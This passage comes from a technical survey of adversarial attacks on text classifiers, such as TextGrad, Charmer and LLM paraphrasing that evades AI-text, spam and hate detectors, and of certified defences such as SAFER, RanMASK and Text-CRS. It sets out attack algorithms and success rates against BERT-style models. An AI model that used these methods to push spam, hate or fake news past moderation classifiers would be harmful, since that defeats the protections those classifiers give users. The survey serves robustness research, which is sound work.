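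Wang and Lin's best method, TTSO++, reached 43.3 percent. During training, it divides the logits by a temperature of about 10 before the softmax, which makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. It also adjusts the temperature for each text. Training takes only about 1.1 times as long as usual.

This result may arise partly because the attack's search lacks useful scores. A network trained with the division must produce larger logits to fit the labels. If it later runs without the division, its probabilities stay close to 0 or 1, and deleting a word barely changes them. Wang and Lin themselves warn that badly calibrated models can seem robust for this reason. An attack that rescaled the scores would be a better test than the default attacks.

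### Choosing positions and words together

A greedy search chooses a replacement for one word before it moves to the next. In the film review, it replaces "superb" with "grandiose" because no other replacement lowers the score as much on its own. Another replacement might work better when combined with a particular change to "charming", but the search would never find that pair.

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, choose positions and words at the same time. Their attack, TextGrad, gives every position i a probability z_i of being changed, and every candidate j at that position a probability u_ij of being inserted. The z_i may add up to at most k, the number of changes allowed, and the u_ij at each position must add up to 1. The attack then repeats three operations:

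1. Draw 20 altered texts at random, using the current probabilities.
2. For each text, compute how far the logit of the original class exceeds the highest logit of any other class, counting a negative lead as zero. Use gradients to find how this lead depends on each z_i and u_ij, and average over the 20 texts.
3. Shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the lead, then correct them so that they satisfy the limits again.

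Another term favours words that fit the sentence. Once a text fools the classifier, the lead counts as zero, so only this term has an effect. After 20 rounds, the attack draws 20 final texts and keeps the successful one that the language model GPT-2 scores as most natural. If none succeeds, it starts again from different probabilities, up to ten times.

TextGrad takes its candidates from a BERT language model. To isolate the effect of the search, Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy search with the same source of candidates. Against ordinary BERT, the greedy search succeeded in 87.8 percent of attempts on SST-2 and 60.4 percent on AG News, compared with 93.5 and 74.5 percent for TextGrad. Without random draws or restarts, TextGrad's success rate on AG News fell to 54.2 percent, below that of the greedy search.

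TextGrad still has one advantage in this comparison because it uses the classifier's weights to compute gradients, while the greedy search uses only scores. An attacker without the weights can create adversarial texts using another model. Texts that TextGrad made against BERT also fooled RoBERTa 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for TextFooler's.

### Six robustly trained models

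Hou and colleagues then attacked six BERT models that had undergone different kinds of robust training. On SST-2, TextGrad succeeded at least 89 percent of the time against each model. The table gives success rates on RTE, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. GBDA is an earlier attack that also uses gradients.

| Robust training | TextFooler | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
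| Adversarial data augmentation | 62.4% | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| The same, with mixup | 65.6% | 75.3% | 87.0% |
| PGD (disturbed word vectors) | 56.2% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| FreeLB | 63.4% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| InfoBERT | 68.4% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| ASCC | 49.4% | 34.7% | 67.5% |

TextGrad beats TextFooler by 14 to 21 percentage points on all six models, although GBDA does slightly better than TextGrad on two of them. A defence that looks moderately successful against TextFooler can therefore still be easy to break.

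Hou and colleagues trained another model on SST-2 against TextFooler, then attacked it in four ways. The results help separate the effect of better search from that of unfamiliar words.

| Attack on SST-2 | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| BAE | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% |

The training nearly halved TextFooler's success rate but barely affected the other attacks. BERT-Attack and BAE also use greedy search, so most of the difference must come from their candidate words and their limits on substitution. TextGrad's better search adds only four to five percentage points to the success rates of those two attacks. A defence built on one candidate set may be more vulnerable to an attacker with different words than to one with a better search.

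Training against TextGrad worked better across attacks but lowered clean accuracy more, from 93.1 to 80.4 percent. It raised accuracy under TextGrad from 6.0 to 50.6 percent and under TextFooler from 16.0 to 33.9 percent.

Many of TextGrad's successes are doubtful because the original label may no longer be correct for the altered text. Four annotators labelled the sentiment of 100 of its altered SST-2 texts, and on average they found that only 43.5 percent kept the original sentiment. The figure for BAE was slightly lower, at 39.8 percent. If the 43.5 percent figure also applied to attacks on the robustly trained models, an attack success rate of 89 percent would include about 39 percentage points of real errors. The defences would then still have a serious weakness, but they would be far from failing completely.

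No one seems to have run TextGrad against the two-step defence. An attacker with the classifier's weights could apply the random substitutions used in post-processing to the texts that TextGrad samples in each round. TextGrad already averages over random texts, so the extra randomness would probably hinder it less than it hinders TextFooler.

### Searches that need fewer queries

Other recent work reduces the number of queries the search needs. The usual word-by-word ranking takes 215 queries for a film review of 215 words. BinarySelect, a method from 2025, removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats this on that half until one word remains. For the same review, it finds one word in about 16 queries.

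The saving does not always last through the whole attack. When Belde and colleagues tested both methods against DistilBERT on IMDB, successful attacks took an average of 425 queries with the usual ranking and 484 with BinarySelect. Halving a text can miss the most important word, and the attack then has to replace more words, here 9 percent of the text instead of 7.

The hybrid methods split the text only until the remaining part is short, then test its words one by one. The best version on this classifier, which starts with whole sentences, needed 362 queries, 15 percent fewer than the usual ranking and 25 percent fewer than BinarySelect. All three methods succeeded in 98 or 99 percent of attempts. On AG News, where texts are short, the best hybrid method reduced the average only from 153 queries to 138.

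These experiments used undefended classifiers. Against the two-step defence, a saving of 15 or even 25 percent would offset few of the extra queries needed to average several answers per text. Removing a whole sentence could also help because it usually changes the score more than removing one word does, so the effect should be easier to distinguish from the random noise. Belde and colleagues did not test this.

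### Misspellings and inserted text

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that inserts, deletes or replaces single characters instead of substituting whole words. It first puts a space at each position in the text in turn and selects the 20 positions where this changes the score most. It then tries every available character at those positions and keeps the most damaging change.

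On AG News, Charmer fooled BERT in 98.5 percent of attempts and changed 3.7 characters on average. TextFooler succeeded in 79.0 percent of attempts and needed changes equivalent to 53 characters. On SST-2, Charmer always succeeded, usually with one or two changes.

Training on word substitutions did not protect BERT against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 against TextGrad, then attacked it with Charmer, limited to changing one character. The attack succeeded in 67.3 percent of attempts, compared with 64.0 percent after ordinary training. They conclude that the training made character attacks easier, but the results had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points over five runs, so the increase may be chance. Training against Charmer reduced Charmer's success rate to 20.3 percent but left TextFooler's unchanged at about 95 percent.

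Post-processing has a more basic problem with misspellings. A word such as "supperb" usually has no entry in the counter-fitted vectors and therefore no candidate set, so the random copies can change only the words around it. That may still help when an attack relies on several changes together, but Charmer often needs only one.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the attack Charmer against two defences, a spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier and a method that encodes similarly spelled words in the same way. Earlier studies had tested these defences only against attackers who could not alter short words, alter the first or last letter of other words, change a word twice, or use characters other than lower-case English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded in 70.3 percent of attempts against the corrector and 1.0 percent against the encoding. When only the restriction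 to lower-case letters was lifted, its success rate rose to 99.2 percent against the corrector and 98.1 percent against the encoding.

Post-processing can replace an inserted word with one of its neighbours but cannot remove it, so if a spammer adds a friendly sentence to a message, every random copy will contain some version of that sentence. Defences that delete words, such as Sample Shielding, at least produce some copies with less of the added text.

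### Paraphrases written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole text, changing its grammar and word order as well as its vocabulary, so replacing words one by one is unlikely to restore the original. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model, guided by one AI-text detector's scores, produced paraphrases that also evaded various other detectors. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to rewrite hateful messages, spam and fake news so that classifiers based on large language models no longer detect them. Neither paper tests a synonym-based defence.

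*From Insight to Exploit* also uses paraphrasing as a defence. GPT-4o rewrites each adversarial text, and the defence succeeds if the classifier labels the new version correctly. This resembles post-processing without a fixed candidate set, so it could in principle also handle misspellings and unfamiliar words. But the test was static, because the attack had finished before GPT-4o rewrote the texts. Back-translation, an older way of paraphrasing an input, also did well in static tests but failed in direct ones.

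## What random substitution can prove

A certificate is a proof that no substitution within a stated set can change the classifier's answer for a particular text. It holds against every attacker who keeps to the set, even one who knows the classifier's weights and every detail of the defence. A failed attack gives no such guarantee, because a better attack may exist. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists.

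*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains certificates with nearly the same procedure as the post-processing step. The technique is randomised smoothing, the vote over many altered copies that Lucas and colleagues tested on images. Changing one word can flip the classifier's answer on a single copy, but it can shift the vote only by a limited amount, and Ye and colleagues calculate that limit.

### Votes and overlapping word sets

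SAFER assigns two sets to every word. The synonym set holds the words an attacker may substitute, those with a word similarity of at least 0.8. The perturbation set holds up to 100 words from which the defence draws. Both sets include the word itself. To classify a text, the system makes many copies and replaces every word in each copy with one drawn uniformly at random from its perturbation set. It then classifies the copies and returns the most frequent label.

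Suppose the perturbation set of "superb" consists of "superb", "splendid", "excellent" and "magnificent", and that of "splendid" consists of "superb", "splendid", "excellent" and "grand". The sets share three of their four words, an overlap of 0.75. If an attacker replaces "superb" with "splendid", three quarters of the random copies still contain one of the shared words, with the same probabilities as before. The classifier labels those copies as it did before, so the attacker can affect only the remaining quarter. At worst, the classifier was right on every copy with "magnificent" and gives every copy with "grand" the same wrong label. The correct class then loses 25 percentage points of the vote and the wrong class gains 25, so the lead shrinks by 50 points.

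With several substitutions, the overlaps multiply, because the system redraws each word independently. If the overlaps are o₁ to o_R, the share of votes that the attacker can affect is

q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R

Ye and colleagues certify a text if

(vote share of the correct class) − (vote share of the runner-up) > 2q

For each word, they use the lowest overlap with any of its synonyms, because the attacker can choose the worst one. In their experiments the attacker may replace every word at once, so the product includes every word in the text.

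| Overlap per word | Substitutions | q | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.226 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.51 | 1.02 (impossible) |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.94 (impossible) |

A lead cannot exceed 1, so no certificate is possible once q reaches 0.5. This happens at the fourteenth substitution if the overlap is 0.95, and at the first if it is 0.5.

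Ye and colleagues also prove that the bound is the tightest possible from the classifier's vote shares alone. For any vote shares, they construct a classifier that performs as badly as the bound allows. Real classifiers rarely do, so a text without a certificate may still be safe.

### Why eight copies are not enough

The criterion uses the vote shares over all possible copies, which the system can only estimate from a sample. Suppose all eight copies of a text get the correct label. A true vote share of p produces this result with probability p⁸, which is 1 percent when p is 0.56. Eight unanimous copies therefore show, at 99 percent confidence, only that the share is at least 0.56 and the lead at least about 0.12. Certifying the text against five substitutions with an overlap of 0.95 requires a lead of 0.45, so eight copies are too few. They are just enough for one such substitution.

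Fifteen copies would support the required lead if they all received the same label, but such agreement is hard to get with randomly garbled text. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 copies and use a simpler, more cautious error bound. For a task with two classes, it subtracts 0.046 from the measured lead. With eight copies, it would subtract 1.15, which is more than the largest possible lead.

The post-processing step has other features that rule out this kind of proof, however many copies it uses.

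| | Post-processing step | SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Words redrawn | 40% of eligible words | every word |
| Combination of copies | sum of logits | count of labels |
| Candidate sets | all words above a similarity threshold | sets of equal size, built to overlap |
| Copies | 8 | 5,000 for a certificate |

The 40 percent rule is the most serious obstacle because it leaves an inserted word in place in 60 percent of the copies, and the original text would almost never have produced those copies. Even if the two words had identical neighbours, the altered and original texts would share only about 40 percent of their copies. One substitution therefore gives a q of about 0.6 and a required lead of 1.2. SAFER avoids this problem because an inserted word is no more likely to appear in a copy than any other member of its set.

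Adding logits also breaks the proof, because a logit has no fixed range and a few copies with extreme logits could outweigh all the others. Averaging probabilities would preserve the proof, because each copy could then change the result only by a limited amount.

The third problem is that Hauser and colleagues do not control the overlap of their candidate sets. One word may have 20 neighbours above the threshold and its synonym 80. Even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one, only a quarter of the draws from the larger set fall within the smaller. These problems mean that the post-processing step would need a redesign to provide a certificate, though they do not make it a worse defence against a particular attack.

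### Certified accuracy and the size of the sets

On IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35 percent of reviews with BERT as the classifier. To adapt BERT, Ye and colleagues trained only its top layer, using texts with randomly substituted words. Ordinary BERT classified 91 percent of unaltered reviews correctly, and 20.1 percent when attacked with TextFooler.

If every word in a review of about 215 words had the same overlap, that overlap would have to exceed 0.997 for q to stay below 0.5. Overlaps this high are possible because of how Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets. They link every word to its synonyms, those synonyms to theirs, and so on, which divides the vocabulary into groups. If a group has at most 100 words, every member gets the whole group as its perturbation set, so swapping one member for another leaves the set unchanged. The overlap is then 1, and the attacker gains nothing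 from the swap. Only words in larger groups, where each word gets its own nearest 100, add to q. The construction also ensures that a word and its synonyms have sets of equal size, which the proof requires.

The maximum set size K therefore involves a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured with a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Maximum set size K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
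|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 |

Small substitution sets keep the copies close to the original text but split many groups of synonyms, so the sets overlap little. With very large sets, nearly every correct answer can be certified, but the copies are so garbled that the classifier is often wrong.

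The method does less well on harder tasks. On Amazon reviews with five classes, certified accuracy was only 24.92 percent.

### What the certificate does not cover

The guarantee applies only to substitutions from the synonym table. Ye and colleagues write that accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35 percent, but this follows only if TextFooler takes its words from the same table, and in practice it accepts less similar words. Three of the four groups that attacked SAFER directly on IMDB succeeded in 46 to 74 percent of attempts. These results do not contradict the proof, because the attacks could use words outside the table.

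The certificate also does not show that substitutions preserve meaning. If substituting a word from the table changes the correct label, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will keep its old answer, which is now wrong.

Another limitation is that the proof concerns the majority over all possible copies, while a running system classifies only a sample. Take a two-class text with a lead of 0.50 and a q of 0.225. An attacker might reduce the lead to 0.05, which leaves the correct class with 52.5 percent of the votes. A system that classifies 100 copies would fail to find a majority for the correct class roughly a third of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the text until it failed. With 5,000 copies, the system would fail about twice in 10,000 attempts. An operator who wants the full benefit of the certificate must therefore run thousands of classifications per text.

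### Interval bound propagation

The certified training of Jia and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a stronger alternative to random copies, uses interval bound propagation, which involves no randomness. The method takes the vectors of a word and all its permitted synonyms and records the lowest and highest value in each position. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce. For example, if one unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.1 and 0.5, its output lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The text is certified if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

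This calculation needs no sampling, so it leaves no statistical uncertainty, but the ranges are wider than necessary. The maximum of 0.7 requires a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and perhaps no synonym has both values. Each layer adds more impossible combinations, so the ranges become too wide to be useful in a network as deep as BERT. The method also assumes one vector per word, whereas BERT may split a synonym into several pieces.

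In Ye and colleagues' comparison using convolutional networks, SAFER certified 81.16 percent of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the 79.74 and 78.74 percent certified by two versions of interval bound propagation. SAFER's main advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with BERT. Using BERT raised the certified share to 87.35 percent.

### RanMASK: certificates without a synonym table

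*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a synonym table by masking words instead of replacing them. Its method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy and takes a majority vote. If a copy hides every word the attacker altered, it is the same whatever the attacker wrote, so the guarantee covers misspellings and unrelated words as well as synonyms. The only restriction is on how many words the attacker may change.

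Let Δ be the probability that at least one altered word remains visible. For an average AG News item of 44 words with 90 percent masked, four words stay visible. If the attacker changed four words, all four are hidden in 67 percent of the copies, so Δ is 0.33. Zeng and colleagues certify a text if

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is a cautious estimate of the correct class's vote share, and β is the share of correct answers among those copies of the original text that show at least one of the words the attacker will change. These are the votes that the attacker could overturn.

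With RoBERTa as the classifier, they report that more than half of AG News texts withstand any change of five words, and more than half of SST-2 texts any change of two. These counts seem to be one too high, because the published algorithm raises its count after each successful check and returns the first number that fails. Even with only 20 percent of the words masked, they credit the typical SST-2 text with withstanding one arbitrary change, although the changed word would be visible in about 80 percent of the masked copies and the criterion cannot hold. If so, the correct figures are four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

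The choice of β also weakens the proof. Zeng and colleagues found that β is close to p when the altered words are in random positions, and used p in its place. But an attacker would choose the most informative words, and copies that show those words are probably classified correctly more often than average. The safe choice is to set β to 1. With a vote share of 0.80 and four altered words, the published rule gives 0.54 and therefore a certificate, but setting β to 1 lowers the result to 0.47, which is too low for one.

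Heavy masking lowers clean accuracy. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2 percent with 40 percent of words masked to 91.1 percent with 90 percent masked, so four visible words are usually enough to identify a news topic. Sentiment depends more on particular words. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 83.3 percent at a masking rate of 70 percent, and at 90 percent the classifier did no better than chance.

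A guarantee for four words is also modest, because TextFooler changed about ten words in an average news item. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank texts.

### Text-CRS: closer synonyms and other edits

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the synonym table but draws close synonyms more often than distant ones, while the augmentation step favours distant ones. Close synonyms help with a certificate because they keep the copies more readable and the votes on them more uniform.

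The guarantee takes the form of a radius. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs one unit, with its second closest two units, and so on. The certificate covers all combinations whose total cost is within the radius. With vote shares p for the correct class and r for the runner-up, the radius is the larger of

ln(p / r) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p + r) / ε

where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in the set. For sets of 50 synonyms and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 39. That covers 39 words replaced with their closest synonyms, or nine words replaced with their fourth closest. Sets of 250 synonyms raise the radius to 196 for the same vote shares, but the copies are then harder to classify.

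Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies per text. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius with 50 synonyms cannot exceed about 89 at the 99.9 percent confidence they require. A 215-word review therefore cannot be certified against replacing every word with its closest synonym at once. SAFER's certificates, by contrast, allow every word to change.

The table gives the certified accuracies reported for BERT on IMDB. CISS, another method in the comparison, combines random noise with interval bound propagation.

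| Synonyms per set | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| 250 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

Text-CRS beats SAFER in every row but does not beat CISS in the last, although Zhang and colleagues state that it is more accurate than both in all settings. They give no radius for these figures, and certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the 89.6 percent for Text-CRS is not necessarily a better result than the 87.35 percent that Ye and colleagues reported for unrestricted use of their table.

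Text-CRS also offers certificates for reordered, inserted and deleted words, which random substitution alone cannot provide. For insertions, it shuffles the text and adds random noise to the word vectors. Certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB was 90.8 percent at the lowest noise level, again without a stated radius. The radius for insertions measures distance between vectors, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of inserted words.

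The methods differ so much in what they permit that their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Method | Classifier | Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | convolutional network | listed synonyms, at every word | 79.7% on IMDB |
| SAFER | BERT | listed synonyms, at every word | 87.4% on IMDB |
| RanMASK | RoBERTa | any change to about four words | over 50% on AG News |
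| Text-CRS | BERT | listed synonyms, up to a total cost | 89.6% on IMDB, radius not stated |

### Growth bounds

Two recent papers limit how strongly a network can react to changes in its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i can change when input number j changes. If a substitution changes the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

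M_i1 |δ₁| + M_i2 |δ₂| + …

Training adds the sum of all the matrix's entries to the error that the network minimises, which pushes the limits down. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) and S4, a newer sequence model. They use BERT only to supply word vectors and keep its weights frozen.

The inequality could yield certificates, but the paper does not report how many texts are certified. Its "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the accuracy under one attack, a particle swarm search. A different search might fool the classifier more often, so the figure is not comparable with those for SAFER or interval bound propagation. For LSTMs, the matrix also covers only the last step in each direction, not the path from every word to the final output.

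The paper's comparison on BERT has a similar problem. It lists accuracies under TextFooler on IMDB of 90.6 percent for the growth bound method, 84.4 percent for Text-CRS and 9.5 percent for SAFER. The Text-CRS figure matches the result of a static test by Zhang and colleagues, who used 500 stored texts that had fooled an undefended classifier. SAFER reached 83.8 percent in that test. The 75-percentage-point gap between Text-CRS and SAFER therefore probably comes from combining different kinds of test.

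Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the network's sensitivity itself changes. With T_ijk as the limit for output i and the pair of inputs j and k, they add this term to the earlier bound:

½ × (sum over all j and k of T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|)

The extra term can only make the bound looser, although they describe the result as a tighter guarantee. The matrix M already limits the sensitivity at every point between the original and the altered text, so the first bound holds without the extra term. A curvature term would help if the first part used the sensitivity at the original text, which is often much lower than the maximum. Penalising curvature may still make training more effective, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

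The experiments do not clearly show such a benefit. The paper reports 90.7 percent "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, and a gain of 23.4 percentage points over the 2025 method. The 90.7 percent is again accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and it counts only texts that the network already classified correctly without the attack. Since clean accuracy was 63.3 percent, the network classified about 57 percent of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 method had an accuracy of 72.8 percent on clean texts and 67.3 percent under attack. If the 67.3 percent counts all texts, as the 2025 paper's definition suggests, the newer method does about ten percentage points worse. Attacks also succeed slightly more often against the newer method, at 9.3 percent compared with 7.6 percent.
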